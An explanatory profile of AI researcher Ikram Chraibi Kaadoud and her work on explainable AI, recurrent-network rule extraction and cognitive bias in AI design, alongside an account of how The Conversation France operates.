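# Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud's articles on AI for The Conversation France

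## The author, the publication and the articles

Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud is an artificial intelligence researcher and cognitive scientist who works in Bordeaux, in south-western France. Her field is explainable AI (XAI), which develops ways to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. She also writes about AI for readers without technical training, and she has been an editor of Binaire, a French blog about computing. The Conversation France is a news site that publishes articles written by academics and edited by journalists.

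Web searches found no author page for Chraibi Kaadoud on The Conversation France and no articles there under her name. This doesn't prove that she wrote none, but the number of articles, their titles, dates, co-authors and arguments are unconfirmed. The most likely places to find them listed are her own website and her full publication list on HAL, the open archive where French researchers deposit their work. She gives her views on explanation, bias and trust in her research papers, talks and project work.

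### Career

Chraibi Kaadoud holds a double master's degree in computer engineering and cognitive science, according to *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*, a biography on the site of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). She received her doctorate from the University of Bordeaux in 2018. The Org's *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*, a third-party career summary, lists the subject of her doctorate as cognitive computing and implicit learning from recurrent neural networks. Implicit learning means picking up the rules of a task without being able to state them, as when a native speaker can tell that a sentence is wrong but can't name the rule it breaks. A recurrent neural network is a program that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what it has read.

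Both halves of that subject involve working out a rule from outside. An experienced technician often can't explain how she knows what comes next in a job, and a network that has learned to predict what comes next can't provide an explanation either. One of Chraibi Kaadoud's early papers, from 2017, deals with extracting implicit knowledge from electrical diagrams. Her HAL page, *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*, lists it along with a poster on the same kind of problem for the 2019 Women in Machine Learning workshop in Vancouver.

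From November 2018 to December 2020 she did industrial research at the consulting firm Onepoint, in Bordeaux. According to *Ikram C*, her own profile on the freelance marketplace Malt, she trained recurrent networks on sequences of Java code to extract the know-how of the developers who wrote it. She also helped set up the firm's research division and supervised three doctoral students.

In January 2021 she moved to explainable AI at IMT Atlantique, an engineering school in Brest. In the slides for a March 2022 talk, *Modeling Implicit Learning*, Chraibi Kaadoud (2022) introduced herself as a post-doctoral researcher in the school's DECIDE team. The work there included explaining the behaviour of an energy plant from its sensor readings, and two 2022 conference papers on that kind of complex system are listed on HAL under *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*. A smaller line of research, on the biases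 of the people who design AI, first appears in a 2021 conference paper, also listed under *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*.

Her last salaried post on record began in September 2023 at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. There she managed the trustworthy AI work of Dihnamic, a European digital innovation hub in Nouvelle-Aquitaine that helps companies and local authorities adopt AI. She coordinated 13 partner institutions in this work and built advisory services for small manufacturers. The project also produced a charter of trustworthy AI.

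Sources disagree on whether she still works at Inria and IMT Atlantique. The IPIE biography lists both roles as current, and The Org lists the Inria one as current. Her Malt profile, which offers her services as an AI strategist and science communicator, says both ended in October 2025. The profile is the better source for the dates because it is her own page and the only one that gives an end date for either job. It is also an advertisement, so its description of her achievements deserves a little more caution than its dates.

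### How The Conversation France works

The Conversation France has published since 2015. Its *Rapport d'impact 2025* (2025) lists 15,500 authors, 24,500 articles since the site's launch and a staff of 17 journalists. Most contributors therefore seem to write for it only occasionally.

The authors are academics in a fairly broad sense. Most are what French universities call *enseignants-chercheurs*, who both teach and do research, but the report's examples also include doctoral students and a research director at the agricultural institute Inrae. Chraibi Kaadoud's posts at IMT Atlantique and Inria would have placed her in that group.

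Academics who write for The Conversation France get help from a professional journalist. In a slide presentation for researchers, the site lists this help among the benefits of taking part, along with a larger audience through reprints and a better chance that the media and public bodies will notice their expertise. Université Paris Cité's *The Conversation*, a page encouraging the university's own staff to contribute, lists similar benefits and adds that the platform can translate articles for readers abroad. The researcher is responsible for the content, and the journalist helps make it readable for people who have never read a scientific paper.

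Universities and research bodies, which employ the authors, provide most of The Conversation France's funding. Their membership fees made up 60% of the total in the 2025 report. Donations and patronage brought in 24%, public subsidies 11%, training 3% and other sources 2%. The publisher is a non-profit association and carries no advertising.

The Conversation France describes itself as independent of all economic and ideological pressure. Its funding removes the pressure to chase clicks for advertisers, but universities pay most of the bill for a publication in which their own staff explain their own research, and they have an obvious interest in looking good. In 2025, after an independent audit, the site obtained certification from the Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard designed by Reporters Without Borders. The standard covers transparency, editorial independence and the quality of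 journalistic practice, so certification doesn't establish whether a given article about AI is right.

Other outlets reprint the articles daily under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone republish a text free of charge on set conditions. Université Paris Cité says the site serves as a bridge to media including *La Croix*, *Le Monde* and *Libération*. An article can therefore reach many more readers than the site has. A reprint on the website of Inria or of the Institut Mines-Télécom, the group to which IMT Atlantique belongs, would be good evidence that an article by Chraibi Kaadoud exists.

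The effects of all this are harder to measure, but the site recorded 781 "impacts" in 2025, compared with more than 560 in 2024. Of the 2025 total, 397 were approaches or mentions by the media, excluding reprints. Another 113 concerned research, and 99 concerned politics and public institutions. The rest concerned civil society, education and business.

Stéphanie Parmentier of Aix-Marseille University wrote two articles on ChatGPT and the book world. The publisher Presses universitaires de France then asked her for a book on the subject, which came out in October 2025. Aurélien Francillon of the Institut Mines-Télécom and Noémie Véron of the University of Lille wrote about access to people's smartphones without their knowledge. In February 2025, the law committee of the National Assembly heard them on a bill with a clause, later dropped, that would have obliged telecoms operators to build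 secret access into their software.

The report defines impact as the lasting effect of information, including changes in what people think and do, but it mostly counts telephone calls, interviews and citations. These show that journalists and officials noticed an author. They are very little evidence of whether ordinary readers understood the subject after reading, which is what one would most want to know about a popular article on AI.

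### Binaire and the published record

Binaire, which is easy to confuse with The Conversation France, is a separate blog about computing that *Le Monde* long hosted on its website. IPIE lists Chraibi Kaadoud as an author and editor there. The blog's tone is collegial. For example, two colleagues introduce a retired professor's short story in a few friendly lines. The blog also publishes interviews with well-known computer scientists and long explanatory pieces.

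*Le métavers, quels métavers ?* (2022), an explainer on virtual worlds by Pascal Guitton and Nicolas Roussel on the blog Binaire, states that the blog works "en collaboration avec theconversation". A reader who remembers a piece by Chraibi Kaadoud from one of the two outlets could easily place it in the other. This may explain the missing articles, though nothing in the record confirms it. The risk of confusion is a reason not to credit a Binaire post to The Conversation France without seeing the article on the latter's site.

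Academic databases are of limited help in finding these articles. HAL lists *The Conversation France* as a periodical, so researchers can deposit articles from the site alongside their scientific papers. None of the five items on the HAL page for her work with the researcher Nicolas Rougier is such an article; they are a conference paper, a preprint, a poster, a journal article and a technical report. CSAuthors, a bibliographic site for computer science, lists at least seven papers by Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud between 2017 and 2023, but it covers scientific publications and would normally omit any newspaper-style articles she had written.

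The technical report among the five, *Neurosmart, une histoire de cerveau et de passionné·e·s de science* ("a story of the brain and of people with a passion for science"), is a 19-page Inria document from 2020 about an outreach project. It is firm evidence, independent of the record at The Conversation France, that she was working on public communication of science by then.

Both outlets hope that clear explanations from specialists will leave the public better informed. *The scientific thinking behind COVID-19 skepticism*, an article on Binaire, gives a reason to doubt this. In it, Crystal Lee reports a study she carried out with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed half a million tweets and more than 41,000 data visualisations, and followed anti-mask groups on Facebook from March to September 2020. Members of these groups had some knowledge of scientific method.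 They questioned how officials had collected the data, taught one another to analyse it, and reached the opposite conclusion from the public health agencies.

Lee argues that telling such people they need more scientific literacy only confirms their suspicion that experts look down on them. She recommends that scientists be open about their doubts and help readers analyze arguments. The study covered one bitter controversy, and most people who read about AI are presumably less entrenched. Still, it suggests that an article about trust in AI should explain where the evidence is weak as well as how the technology works.

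### Trained models and black boxes

The problem that Chraibi Kaadoud works on comes from the way engineers now build most AI systems. In *Explaining AI systems*, an article for the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) compare two traditions, symbolic AI and deep learning. Symbolic AI relies on logic that a person can read, such as a rule that a valve must close when the temperature passes 90 degrees. Deep learning systems learn from examples instead, without anyone writing down the rules.

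A model, in this sense, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, known as parameters. Training sets those numbers. Suppose someone wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area, with the formula

rent = *a* × area

and *a* starts at 10. The first example is a flat of 40 square metres that lets for 600 euros. The formula predicts 400, which is 200 too low, so the training program raises *a* a little, in proportion to the error and to the area:

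new *a* = 10 + 0.0001 × 200 × 40 = 10.8

The prediction for the same flat is now 432 euros. The program repeats this over thousands of flats until the errors stop shrinking and *a* settles at, say, 15. The formula with that value is the trained model. It may not be very good, but anyone can see that each extra square metre adds 15 euros to the predicted rent. Researchers call a model interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to follow its workings directly.

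A neural network learns in much the same way but with a far bigger formula. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive:

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Suppose a network takes ten facts about each flat and has one layer of 100 units, followed by a single output that adds up what the units pass on. The layer has 10 × 100 weights and 100 constants, and the output has 100 weights and one constant, for a total of 1,201 parameters. This is tiny compared with large language models, which have billions.

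Training, rather than a person, set those 1,201 numbers, and none of them has a meaning such as "close to a station". How one weight affects the predicted rent depends on which other units are active for that flat. Even if you checked every multiplication by hand, you wouldn't have a reason to give a tenant.

Recurrent networks, the kind Chraibi Kaadoud studied for her doctorate, add a further difficulty. At each step the network combines the new item with its memory of the earlier ones. In the simplest version the memory after step *t* is

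*h*ₜ = *f*(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

where *x*ₜ is the new item, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous memory, *W*, *U* and *b* hold the trained parameters, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps the values within bounds. How the network treats the twentieth item can thus depend on all nineteen before it.

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. If a company refuses to publish its model, publishing it would end the secrecy, but a network whose parameters are all public can still be a black box.

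Stéphane Natkin, an emeritus professor at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, thinks it matters whether we understand why things happen, even when the predictions are good. He made the point in a comic tale for Binaire, *Isaac, la pomme et l'IA*, which he wrote after hearing the head of the French weather service talk on the radio about replacing mathematical models with AI ones. In the tale, a young man named Isaac N. sees an apple fall and asks his AI to analyse every video of falling apples on the internet. The answer, with a probability of error below 10⁻²⁴, is that an apple falls when you let go of it. Because Isaac can now predict what apples will do, he never asks why they fall, and nobody discovers gravitation.

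The story is a caricature. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a good forecast but doesn't need to know the physics, and a model that predicts well may be useful even if nobody understands it. But when a prediction fails, or a person wants to contest a decision based on it, somebody has to find the reason. The story also leaves out that Isaac could have studied his successful predictor to see what rule it had learned, which is roughly what Chraibi Kaadoud set out to do with recurrent networks.

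## What it means to explain an AI system

In the slides for her March 2022 talk, Chraibi Kaadoud borrows a definition under which an AI system is explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its workings clear or easy to understand. In *Automata-based Explainable Representation for a Complex System of Multivariate Times Series* (2022), Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and colleagues add that an explanation should be complete in itself and should fit what its audience already knows and expects. So an accurate account that satisfies a data scientist may explain nothing to a bank customer.

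The same team gives several reasons for explaining AI systems. Explanations make it easier for users to control a system and to accept it, they improve people's understanding, and the law sometimes requires them. Control and acceptance can conflict, because control requires an explanation that exposes faults, while a reassuring explanation may lead people to accept a system they shouldn't.

According to Berkouk and colleagues, questions about how to explain deep learning emerged mainly in 2016, after a call for research from DARPA, a US Department of Defense agency that funds a great deal of academic work. Companies now also want explanations of the systems they use, as do citizens when a public office uses an algorithm to handle their cases.

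### A refused loan

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a points system. Applicants get one point for every 100 euros of monthly income and lose two for every 100 euros of monthly debt repayments. The bank lends to anyone with at least 10 points. A woman who earns 2,400 euros and repays 800 has

24 − 2 × 8 = 8

points, so the bank refuses her. The points system is an interpretable model, and anyone who can do the sum can see the reason. With repayments of 700 euros she would have had 10 points and got the loan.

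Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network because it predicts defaults better. The bank can't tell from the network itself why an application was refused, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One method makes many small changes to the application and records how the answer changes. Another fits a simple rule to many of the network's decisions. Suppose the rule "refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 30% of income" matches the network on 95 applications out of 100. The woman's repayments are a third of her income, so the bank tells her this is why it refused her.

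That explanation is clear but may be false. The network might have refused her because of her postcode, in which case the rule gives the right answer for the wrong reason. She could spend a year paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again.

The bank's engineer wants to know whether the network relies on postcodes across all applications and which kinds of applicant it gets wrong. A chart of how strongly each input affects thousands of decisions would help him but would be of little use to the woman. She wants to know which facts counted against her, whether the bank has them right and what she could change.

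In *Opening the Black Box*, Martens recalls a similar real case in which Apple's credit card gave a man a much higher limit than his wife although they shared their assets, and Apple couldn't explain its algorithm's decision. Explanations can also be unclear to professionals. In *Why we need 'explainable' AI*, Steyer, Vuarin and Ben Mahmoud-Jouini discuss tools that colour the parts of a lung X-ray that mattered most to the result. Medical staff who don't know the tool find the coloured patches ambiguous.

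The obvious remedy is to use interpretable models wherever possible. An Inria course for schoolteachers (2022), which includes a figure adapted from Chraibi Kaadoud's teaching material, gives the usual objection: a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is explainable, but its predictions aren't always the most interesting ones. Deep learning is harder to explain but can give much more useful results. This trade-off is only a tendency, so a bank can still try the simple model first, and it has no reason to give up the explanation if that model predicts defaults about as well as a deep learning model.

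In her slides, Chraibi Kaadoud uses "interpretability" slightly differently, to mean the capacity to take apart the inner mechanisms of a black box, whether or not anyone understands the parts. Explainability then depends on whether the result makes sense to somebody. She can therefore speak of an "interpretable LSTM", although no one could follow an LSTM just by looking at its numbers.

### Drawing what a recurrent network has learned

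An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory. Each memory cell holds a value *c*, and three "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step, control what happens to it:

*c*ₜ = forget × *c*ₜ₋₁ + input × new information

*h*ₜ = output × *f*(*c*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is what the cell passes on, and *f* keeps it within bounds. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell keeps its old value exactly, so the network can carry a fact across many steps.

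Chraibi Kaadoud wanted to know whether such a network would learn rules that nobody had made explicit. The method she developed with Nicolas Rougier and Frédéric Alexandre has training, extraction and validation phases.

She trained the network on sequences of letters from the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that the psychologist Arthur Reber devised in the 1960s to study implicit learning in people. BTXSE and BPVVE obey the grammar, but BTPPPPPE doesn't. A harder version puts one sequence inside another, as in BPBTXSEPE, where the P near the beginning must appear again near the end. The network has to retain that P while it processes the five letters in between.

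The network received each sequence as pairs of a current letter and the next one. BTXSE, for example, gives B→T, T→X, X→S and S→E. After training the network on 200,000 valid sequences, she tested it on other valid sequences and on random ones. A network "accepts" a sequence if it predicts every next letter correctly, so a good network should accept nearly all valid sequences and almost no invalid ones. On a third version of the grammar, a continuous stream of letters, all of the network's predictions were correct over 30,000 streams of 100,000 letters each.

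By this point the network has learned the rules implicitly, as a native speaker learns grammar. To extract the rules, the researcher runs the network on test sequences and records its internal state at every step. Each state is a list of eight numbers, because the hidden layer has four blocks of two cells.

A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the states into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until nothing changes. "Nearest" means the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers:

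*d*(*p*, *q*) = √[(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …]

If each state had two numbers instead of eight, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8) would be 0.14 apart, while (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) would be 1.13 apart. The algorithm would probably group the first two states together and put (0.9, 0.1) in another group.

The automaton comes last. It is a diagram of states and labelled transitions that shows which sequences are allowed. Each group becomes a node, and each step from one state to the next becomes an arrow. The example in the slides has five steps, with the letters *a* to *e* as inputs, and the recorded states fall into groups 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0.

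| Time | Input | Group | What the program draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | A start node, node 0 and an arrow between them |
| 1 | b | 1 | Node 1 and an arrow from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | c | 2 | Node 2 and an arrow from 1 to 2 |
| 3 | d | 2 | A loop from node 2 to itself |
| 4 | e | 0 | An arrow from 2 back to 0 |

Each arrow has a letter, a time step and a count. If the network reads another *b* at time 5 and moves to group 1 again, the program adds a label to the existing arrow from 0 to 1 and raises its count from 1 to 2. Over thousands of steps, the arrows with the highest counts show which transitions the network makes most often.

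The diagram depends heavily on *k*, the number of groups. With a single group, the example shrinks to one node with loops for *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, which would allow those letters in any order. If every recorded state has its own group, the diagram is just a transcript of the test. A person has to judge which value in between gives a useful diagram. K-means also usually starts from randomly placed centres, so two runs on the same network can produce different diagrams.

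To validate the automaton, Chraibi Kaadoud traces a sequence through it from the start node, checking at each step for an arrow labelled with the next letter. If there is none, the automaton rejects the sequence. She concludes that the network had learned both the local context of each prediction and the order of the whole sequence, in line with the original grammar. She also warns that an automaton built from a small test shows only the part of the network's knowledge that the test used.

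The Reber grammar makes this check easy because the correct grammar is already known. Electrical diagrams, the industrial problem behind her doctorate, have no official grammar. She studied three real sets of diagrams, of 30, 31 and 86 pages, and wrote by hand a grammar with 15 nodes and 25 arrows. Experts at the company Algo'Tech approved it. Her extraction from the network covered the first 79 time steps and used 41 groups, and a drawing with that many can be much busier than the approved grammar.

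### A power station and a puzzle

At IMT Atlantique, Chraibi Kaadoud applied the same drawing technique to machinery. She and her colleagues used data from a thermal power station with five boilers, where 377 sensors took readings every ten minutes for three years. The published results cover 92 sensors on one boiler.

The method puts all the readings on a common scale and treats those from the same moment as a single list of numbers. K-means groups similar moments, and each group counts as a state of the boiler. A score of how well the groups separate can suggest how many to use, but people who know the plant make the final decision. The program then draws the automaton and "unfolds" it into a timeline, which shows the boiler staying in state 1 for some hours, moving to state 2 and later returning. The automaton summarises the plant's data with a transparent model and no neural network,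 so it explains a boiler rather than an AI.

Processing was fast enough. A day's data from the 92 sensors took under two seconds, even with 100 groups, and more than two years of data took about 20 minutes.

Thirteen people then judged four drawings by questionnaire, six from a firm that handles the station's data and seven from a firm that builds websites and interfaces. The data firm's staff rejected the plain automaton and liked a timeline of coloured blocks best, with wider blocks for longer states. The interface firm's staff preferred a version with extra figures on how fast the readings were changing. The team interprets this to mean that newcomers to a field want more information about the system, while people who know the field seem not to need it. Respondents at both firms set the limit for a readable graph at between 5 and 10 nodes, far fewer than the 41 groups in the electrical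 study.

This is decent evidence that audiences differ in what they like, but much weaker evidence that anyone understood the boiler. The paper defines a representation's intelligibility as the degree to which an expert can predict how a change in a reading will change the system's state. The questionnaire asked people to rate the drawings, which is much easier than making such a prediction. None of the thirteen appears to have been a technician who maintains the station.

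In *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Bennetot and colleagues (2022) studied a program that learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by trial and error. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Psychologists use the puzzle to study how children solve problems.

The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a score *Q* for each possible move *a* in each position *s*. After a move that brings a reward *r* and leads to position *s*′, the program updates the score:

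new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × best *Q* in *s*′ − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a move starts with a score of 0 and earns no reward itself, but leads to a position whose best move has a score of 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its new score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. In this way, credit for the solution spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

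The researchers assumed that they could see only the program's moves, not its table of scores, as when a person watches a robot. They used a trained recurrent network that had formed its own internal representation of the puzzle, and extracted automata for different stages of the program's training. The "Aha! moment" is when the automaton stops changing and the program no longer learns.

The name is a bit too strong. A program that has settled into a poor way of playing also stops changing, so the stable diagram is more informative alongside a record of how well the program plays. The automaton also comes from the recurrent network, not the Q-learning program, so if the network represents the program inaccurately, the diagram will explain the network rather than the program.

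### Clear explanations and true ones

The same worry applies to every post-hoc method, especially those that use only the system's answers. In *Interprétabilité et explicabilité pour l'apprentissage machine*, Denis and Varenne warn that an explanation can persuade more than it informs. In *De la boîte noire à la boîte blanche*, Lacroux (2026) asks whether "explainability" is the right word in medicine when the methods seem to rest on rules of thumb and give unstable results. A doctor who gets different explanations for the same scan on different days has reason to doubt them.

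The best reply is to test the explanation against the model. A bank can change only the postcode in the woman's application and see whether the network now accepts her. If it does, the explanation based on her repayments was at best incomplete. A researcher can test an automaton by running it and the network on the same new sequences, including some the network gets wrong, and counting how often they agree. Chraibi Kaadoud's validation mainly compares the automaton with the grammar. This is nearly equivalent when the network is almost perfect, but a faithful automaton should also reproduce a flawed network's mistakes. Her method does have the advantage of starting from the network's internal states, which provide more information than its answers alone.

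The problem is easy to overlook with chatbots because they will write out reasons for an answer on request. Those reasons are more output from the same kind of network, and their fluency doesn't prove that the network calculated the answer that way. The postcode test works here too. A user can change a fact that may have influenced the answer and check whether that fact ever appears in the stated reasons.

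People also have to use the explanation sensibly, and a better explanation may do little for someone who would accept the system's answer anyway. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, Barot (2024) treats opacity and users' biased trust in a system as two separate obstacles to human oversight. *Comment les biais cognitifs affectent la prise de décision assistée par l'IA* (2024) reviews the cognitive biases that affect decisions made with AI explanations.

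A broader complaint is that more than ten years of research have produced no method that commands a consensus. Berkouk and colleagues make this complaint in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, the overview of their July 2025 series for the French data protection authority, where they describe an extremely wide range of methods. They devote the last of the three parts to the sociology of the field.

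Chraibi Kaadoud's emphasis on audiences gives one reason not to expect a single best method, since an engineer and a loan applicant may need different explanations. But differences in audience can't justify every disagreement between methods. If two methods give incompatible reasons when the same applicant asks the same question about the same refusal, they can't both be right, and a mature field would have an agreed way to find out which is wrong.

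*Vers l'XAI sémantique* (Bollaert and Coppin, 2024) is closer to her approach. Bollaert and Coppin work at IMT Atlantique, in the laboratory where she did her post-doctoral research. They argue that researchers in explainable AI have gained less than they hoped from social science accounts of how people explain things to one another. They also point to the lack of agreed definitions, and propose a "semantic" explainable AI as the field's third wave.

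The power-station study partly supports them. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues took their idea of explanation from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and put the audience at its centre. But they designed the drawings with little involvement from that audience, and they list this among the possible reasons for the data firm's cool response to the version with extra figures. They did ask for feedback, though, which is how they learned of the problem. The limit of 5 to 10 nodes came from the people who had to read the graphs, and designers can already use it.

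## Human thinking, bias and misconceptions about AI

Chraibi Kaadoud used a recurrent network to model how experts might have learned things that they know but can't put into words. Her research on bias also concerns people, in this case the designers of AI systems.

### Learning rules without noticing

In a typical experiment on implicit learning, volunteers memorise a few dozen strings of letters without being told that the strings follow a grammar. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules and asks them to sort new strings into valid and invalid ones. The volunteers do better than chance but struggle to say what the rules are. Reber published his study of this effect in 1967.

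In her 2022 slides, Chraibi Kaadoud lists four traits of implicit learning in people. They can't put the rules they have learned into explicit categories. What they have learned affects their reasoning when they later learn new rules. They don't learn from examples marked as right or wrong. The knowledge is hidden in the order of their actions, so an observer has to look for it in sequences of behaviour.

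Her network fits the last two traits fairly well. It trained only on valid sequences, so it never saw an example marked as wrong, and it learned an order.

Psychologists have long argued over whether volunteers in these experiments learn rules, since they may only remember common pairs of letters. Remembering pairs isn't enough for the harder Reber grammar, because a letter near the end depends on one near the beginning. If the two possible letters are equally common, a learner who knows only pairs will guess the later one correctly half the time. Chraibi Kaadoud's network made no mistakes on long streams of such strings, so it must have kept the earlier letter in memory.

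The comparison with people is limited in several ways. The network needed 200,000 sequences, thousands of times more than a volunteer sees. It also received the correct answer at every step, whereas the volunteer only memorises. Unlike the volunteers, the network ended up nearly perfect.

Awareness is a harder problem. A person who can't state a grammar rule can usually state other things she knows, so calling her knowledge of the rule implicit distinguishes it from the rest. The network can't state anything, so all of its knowledge is implicit in a rather trivial sense. The experiments in the slides also don't test whether learning one grammar affects learning the next, as the second trait would require. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one.

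The network shows that a learner can pick up these rules from examples alone, but it is weak evidence that people learn them the same way.

Other researchers now use psychology to study chatbots. Stefano Palminteri, of the French medical research institute Inserm, explains why in his article for The Conversation, *When psychologists decode the reasoning of artificial intelligences*. He points out that people discovered many of the abilities of large language models by using them, and that the designers hadn't anticipated these abilities. If you can't tell from a system's design what it can do, you have to test its behaviour, as psychologists have always done with people.

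### From a person's bias to a system's

Chraibi Kaadoud also teaches AI ethics and bias, according to IPIE. "Bias" has two easily confused meanings here. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement that can lead to error. Catellani and Piastra (2025), in *Biases and debiasing in human and artificial intelligence*, connect it with the mental shortcuts people use when deciding or arguing. An algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a system's outputs that often disadvantages a group.

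A person's cognitive bias can lead to bias in the data used to train a model. Suppose a company wants a model that shortlists job applicants. Its engineer trains the model on records of the people the company hired over the past ten years, because those records come to mind first. They contain nothing about the good applicants the company turned away. In *Qu'est ce que l'IA et qu'est ce que ce n'est pas ?*, Lagarrigue and Viéville (2021) give the simpler example of data that describe all cats as grey, which will produce useless results for cats of other colours.

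The model also needs labels, the answers it should learn to give. The engineer uses managers' ratings of their staff. If managers give higher ratings to people who resemble them, the model will learn to predict that preference accurately. The choice of goal can also introduce bias. A model built to find people likely to stay five years may give lower scores to anyone who has taken time off to look after children.

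The last chance to catch all this is the test. Suppose the engineer tries the model on 900 men and 100 women, and it gives the right answer for 873 of the men and 70 of the women. Its overall accuracy is

(873 + 70) / 1,000 = 94.3%

He expected the model to work, so he stops checking when he sees that it is 94% accurate. But the model is wrong about 3% of the men and 30% of the women, which he would have found by calculating the error rate for each group separately.

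The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, describes similar habits among software developers. Those used to one system's rules try to reproduce them in another, and some choose solutions because they readily remember an example. According to the IPU, controlled laboratory studies have found that cognitive biases harm software development in several ways, including more defects and less original designs.

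Even people who explain bias to the public can overlook it. Lagarrigue and Viéville write that AI can draw on case law to give a more reliable sentence than a judge who trusts only her memory. Such a system might well be more consistent, but case law consists of earlier judges' decisions. If those judges punished one group more harshly, the model would learn to do the same.

Some algorithmic bias doesn't come from cognitive bias. Even a careful team may have few examples of a group because the group is small, and its model will then probably make more mistakes about that group. More data might solve this problem, but making designers more aware of their own biases wouldn't.

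AI systems also influence people. The abstract of *eXplainable Artificial intelligence*, an introductory talk listed on HAL, describes a loop in which people shape algorithms through their biases, their habits and the data they provide, and the algorithms then affect users on a large scale. Whether Chraibi Kaadoud gave the talk is unconfirmed. In the hiring example, managers who see only the model's shortlist will hire from it, and next year's training data will contain their choices.

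Explanations can help break the loop. De Brito Duarte and Campos describe two errors in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, relying on a system too much and relying on it too little. Proposed remedies include explainable AI and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them write down their own first. The researchers warn that these remedies may reduce some biases but worsen others.

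### What designers believe about their own biases

Most remedies for algorithmic bias are technical, such as rebalancing the data. Cazes, Franiatte and colleagues, including Chraibi Kaadoud, argue in *Evaluation of the sensitivity of cognitive biases in the design of artificial intelligence* (2021) that these remedies leave out the designers. They set out to test whether people who design AI systems are aware that their own cognitive biases affect what they produce. They presented the work in July 2021 at a meeting for young AI researchers in Bordeaux.

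The study covers three biases. Conformity bias is the tendency to go along with the group, as when an engineer uses a dataset because everyone on the team does. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, as the engineer who stopped testing at 94% did. Illusory correlation is seeing a connection between two unrelated things.

Suppose the engineer believes that people who have changed jobs often will soon leave again. The company's records show that 10 of 50 such people left within a year, as did 40 of the 200 others. The rate is 20% in both groups, but he remembers the ten who fit his belief. If he only adds past job changes to the model's inputs, training will probably give them little weight, because the data show no connection. But if he labels applications as "risky" by hand, his belief goes into the labels and the model will learn it. Testing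 the model against those labels will then make it appear to work well.

In the first results, designers said they believe their decisions are subject to all three biases. This is a little surprising, since people tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. If later results confirm this, a course that only tells designers that biases exist would teach them little. They would benefit more from a routine that doesn't depend on noticing a bias in the moment, such as having a second person label the data.

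The team called the work a "pre-experimentation", and the result is about what designers believe. A designer can sincerely agree that confirmation bias affects her decisions and still miss it when test results look good. She may also agree because it sounds more responsible than denying it. A stronger study would give designers records in which job changes and leaving are unrelated, suggest that they are related, and count how many designers build that link into their systems.

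The authors of *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review from psychology, think that what psychologists already know about bias can help to explain and reduce its effects on AI. That is also the idea behind the designer study.​

### Public beliefs about AI, in 2021 and now

In December 2021 four of Chraibi Kaadoud's Inria colleagues wrote two short articles for *Lecture Jeune*, a magazine about young people's reading. One of them, Frédéric Alexandre, had developed the extraction method with her. All four had worked on Inria's public online course on AI, for which she also made teaching material. The articles show which beliefs about AI her colleagues thought worth correcting.

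Lagarrigue and Viéville begin by challenging the belief that a computer that takes dictation understands what it hears. They say they dictated the opening of their own article and the machine understood nothing. Speech consists of about fifty basic sounds. The program cuts the recording into small pieces, matches them with sounds and then words, and picks the most probable sequence.

This is a fair account of dictation, but it is less convincing for AI in general. A chatbot has to answer questions about a text, whereas a dictation program only has to match sounds with words. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, challenge the sharp line between genuine human understanding and what machines do. They argue that people who draw this line often idealise human thought, and that people and AI systems share some weaknesses, including bias and distorted memory. These shared weaknesses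 don't prove that a chatbot understands anything, but they do mean that we can't settle the question from its mistakes alone.

Lagarrigue and Viéville also say that AI works only on specific tasks, and that a general problem solver could not, in theory, perform well. They don't name the theory, but the well-known "no free lunch" theorem is similar. Suppose a program must guess the next binary digit after 0101. It could be 0 or 1, and averaged over both possibilities, every method of guessing does equally well. But the problems people care about share patterns that a random sample of all possible problems would not, and a system that learns those patterns can be good at many tasks.

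The 2021 claim about general systems was wrong, and the article would be more accurate for teaching without it. General-purpose language models now translate, write software and do research mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

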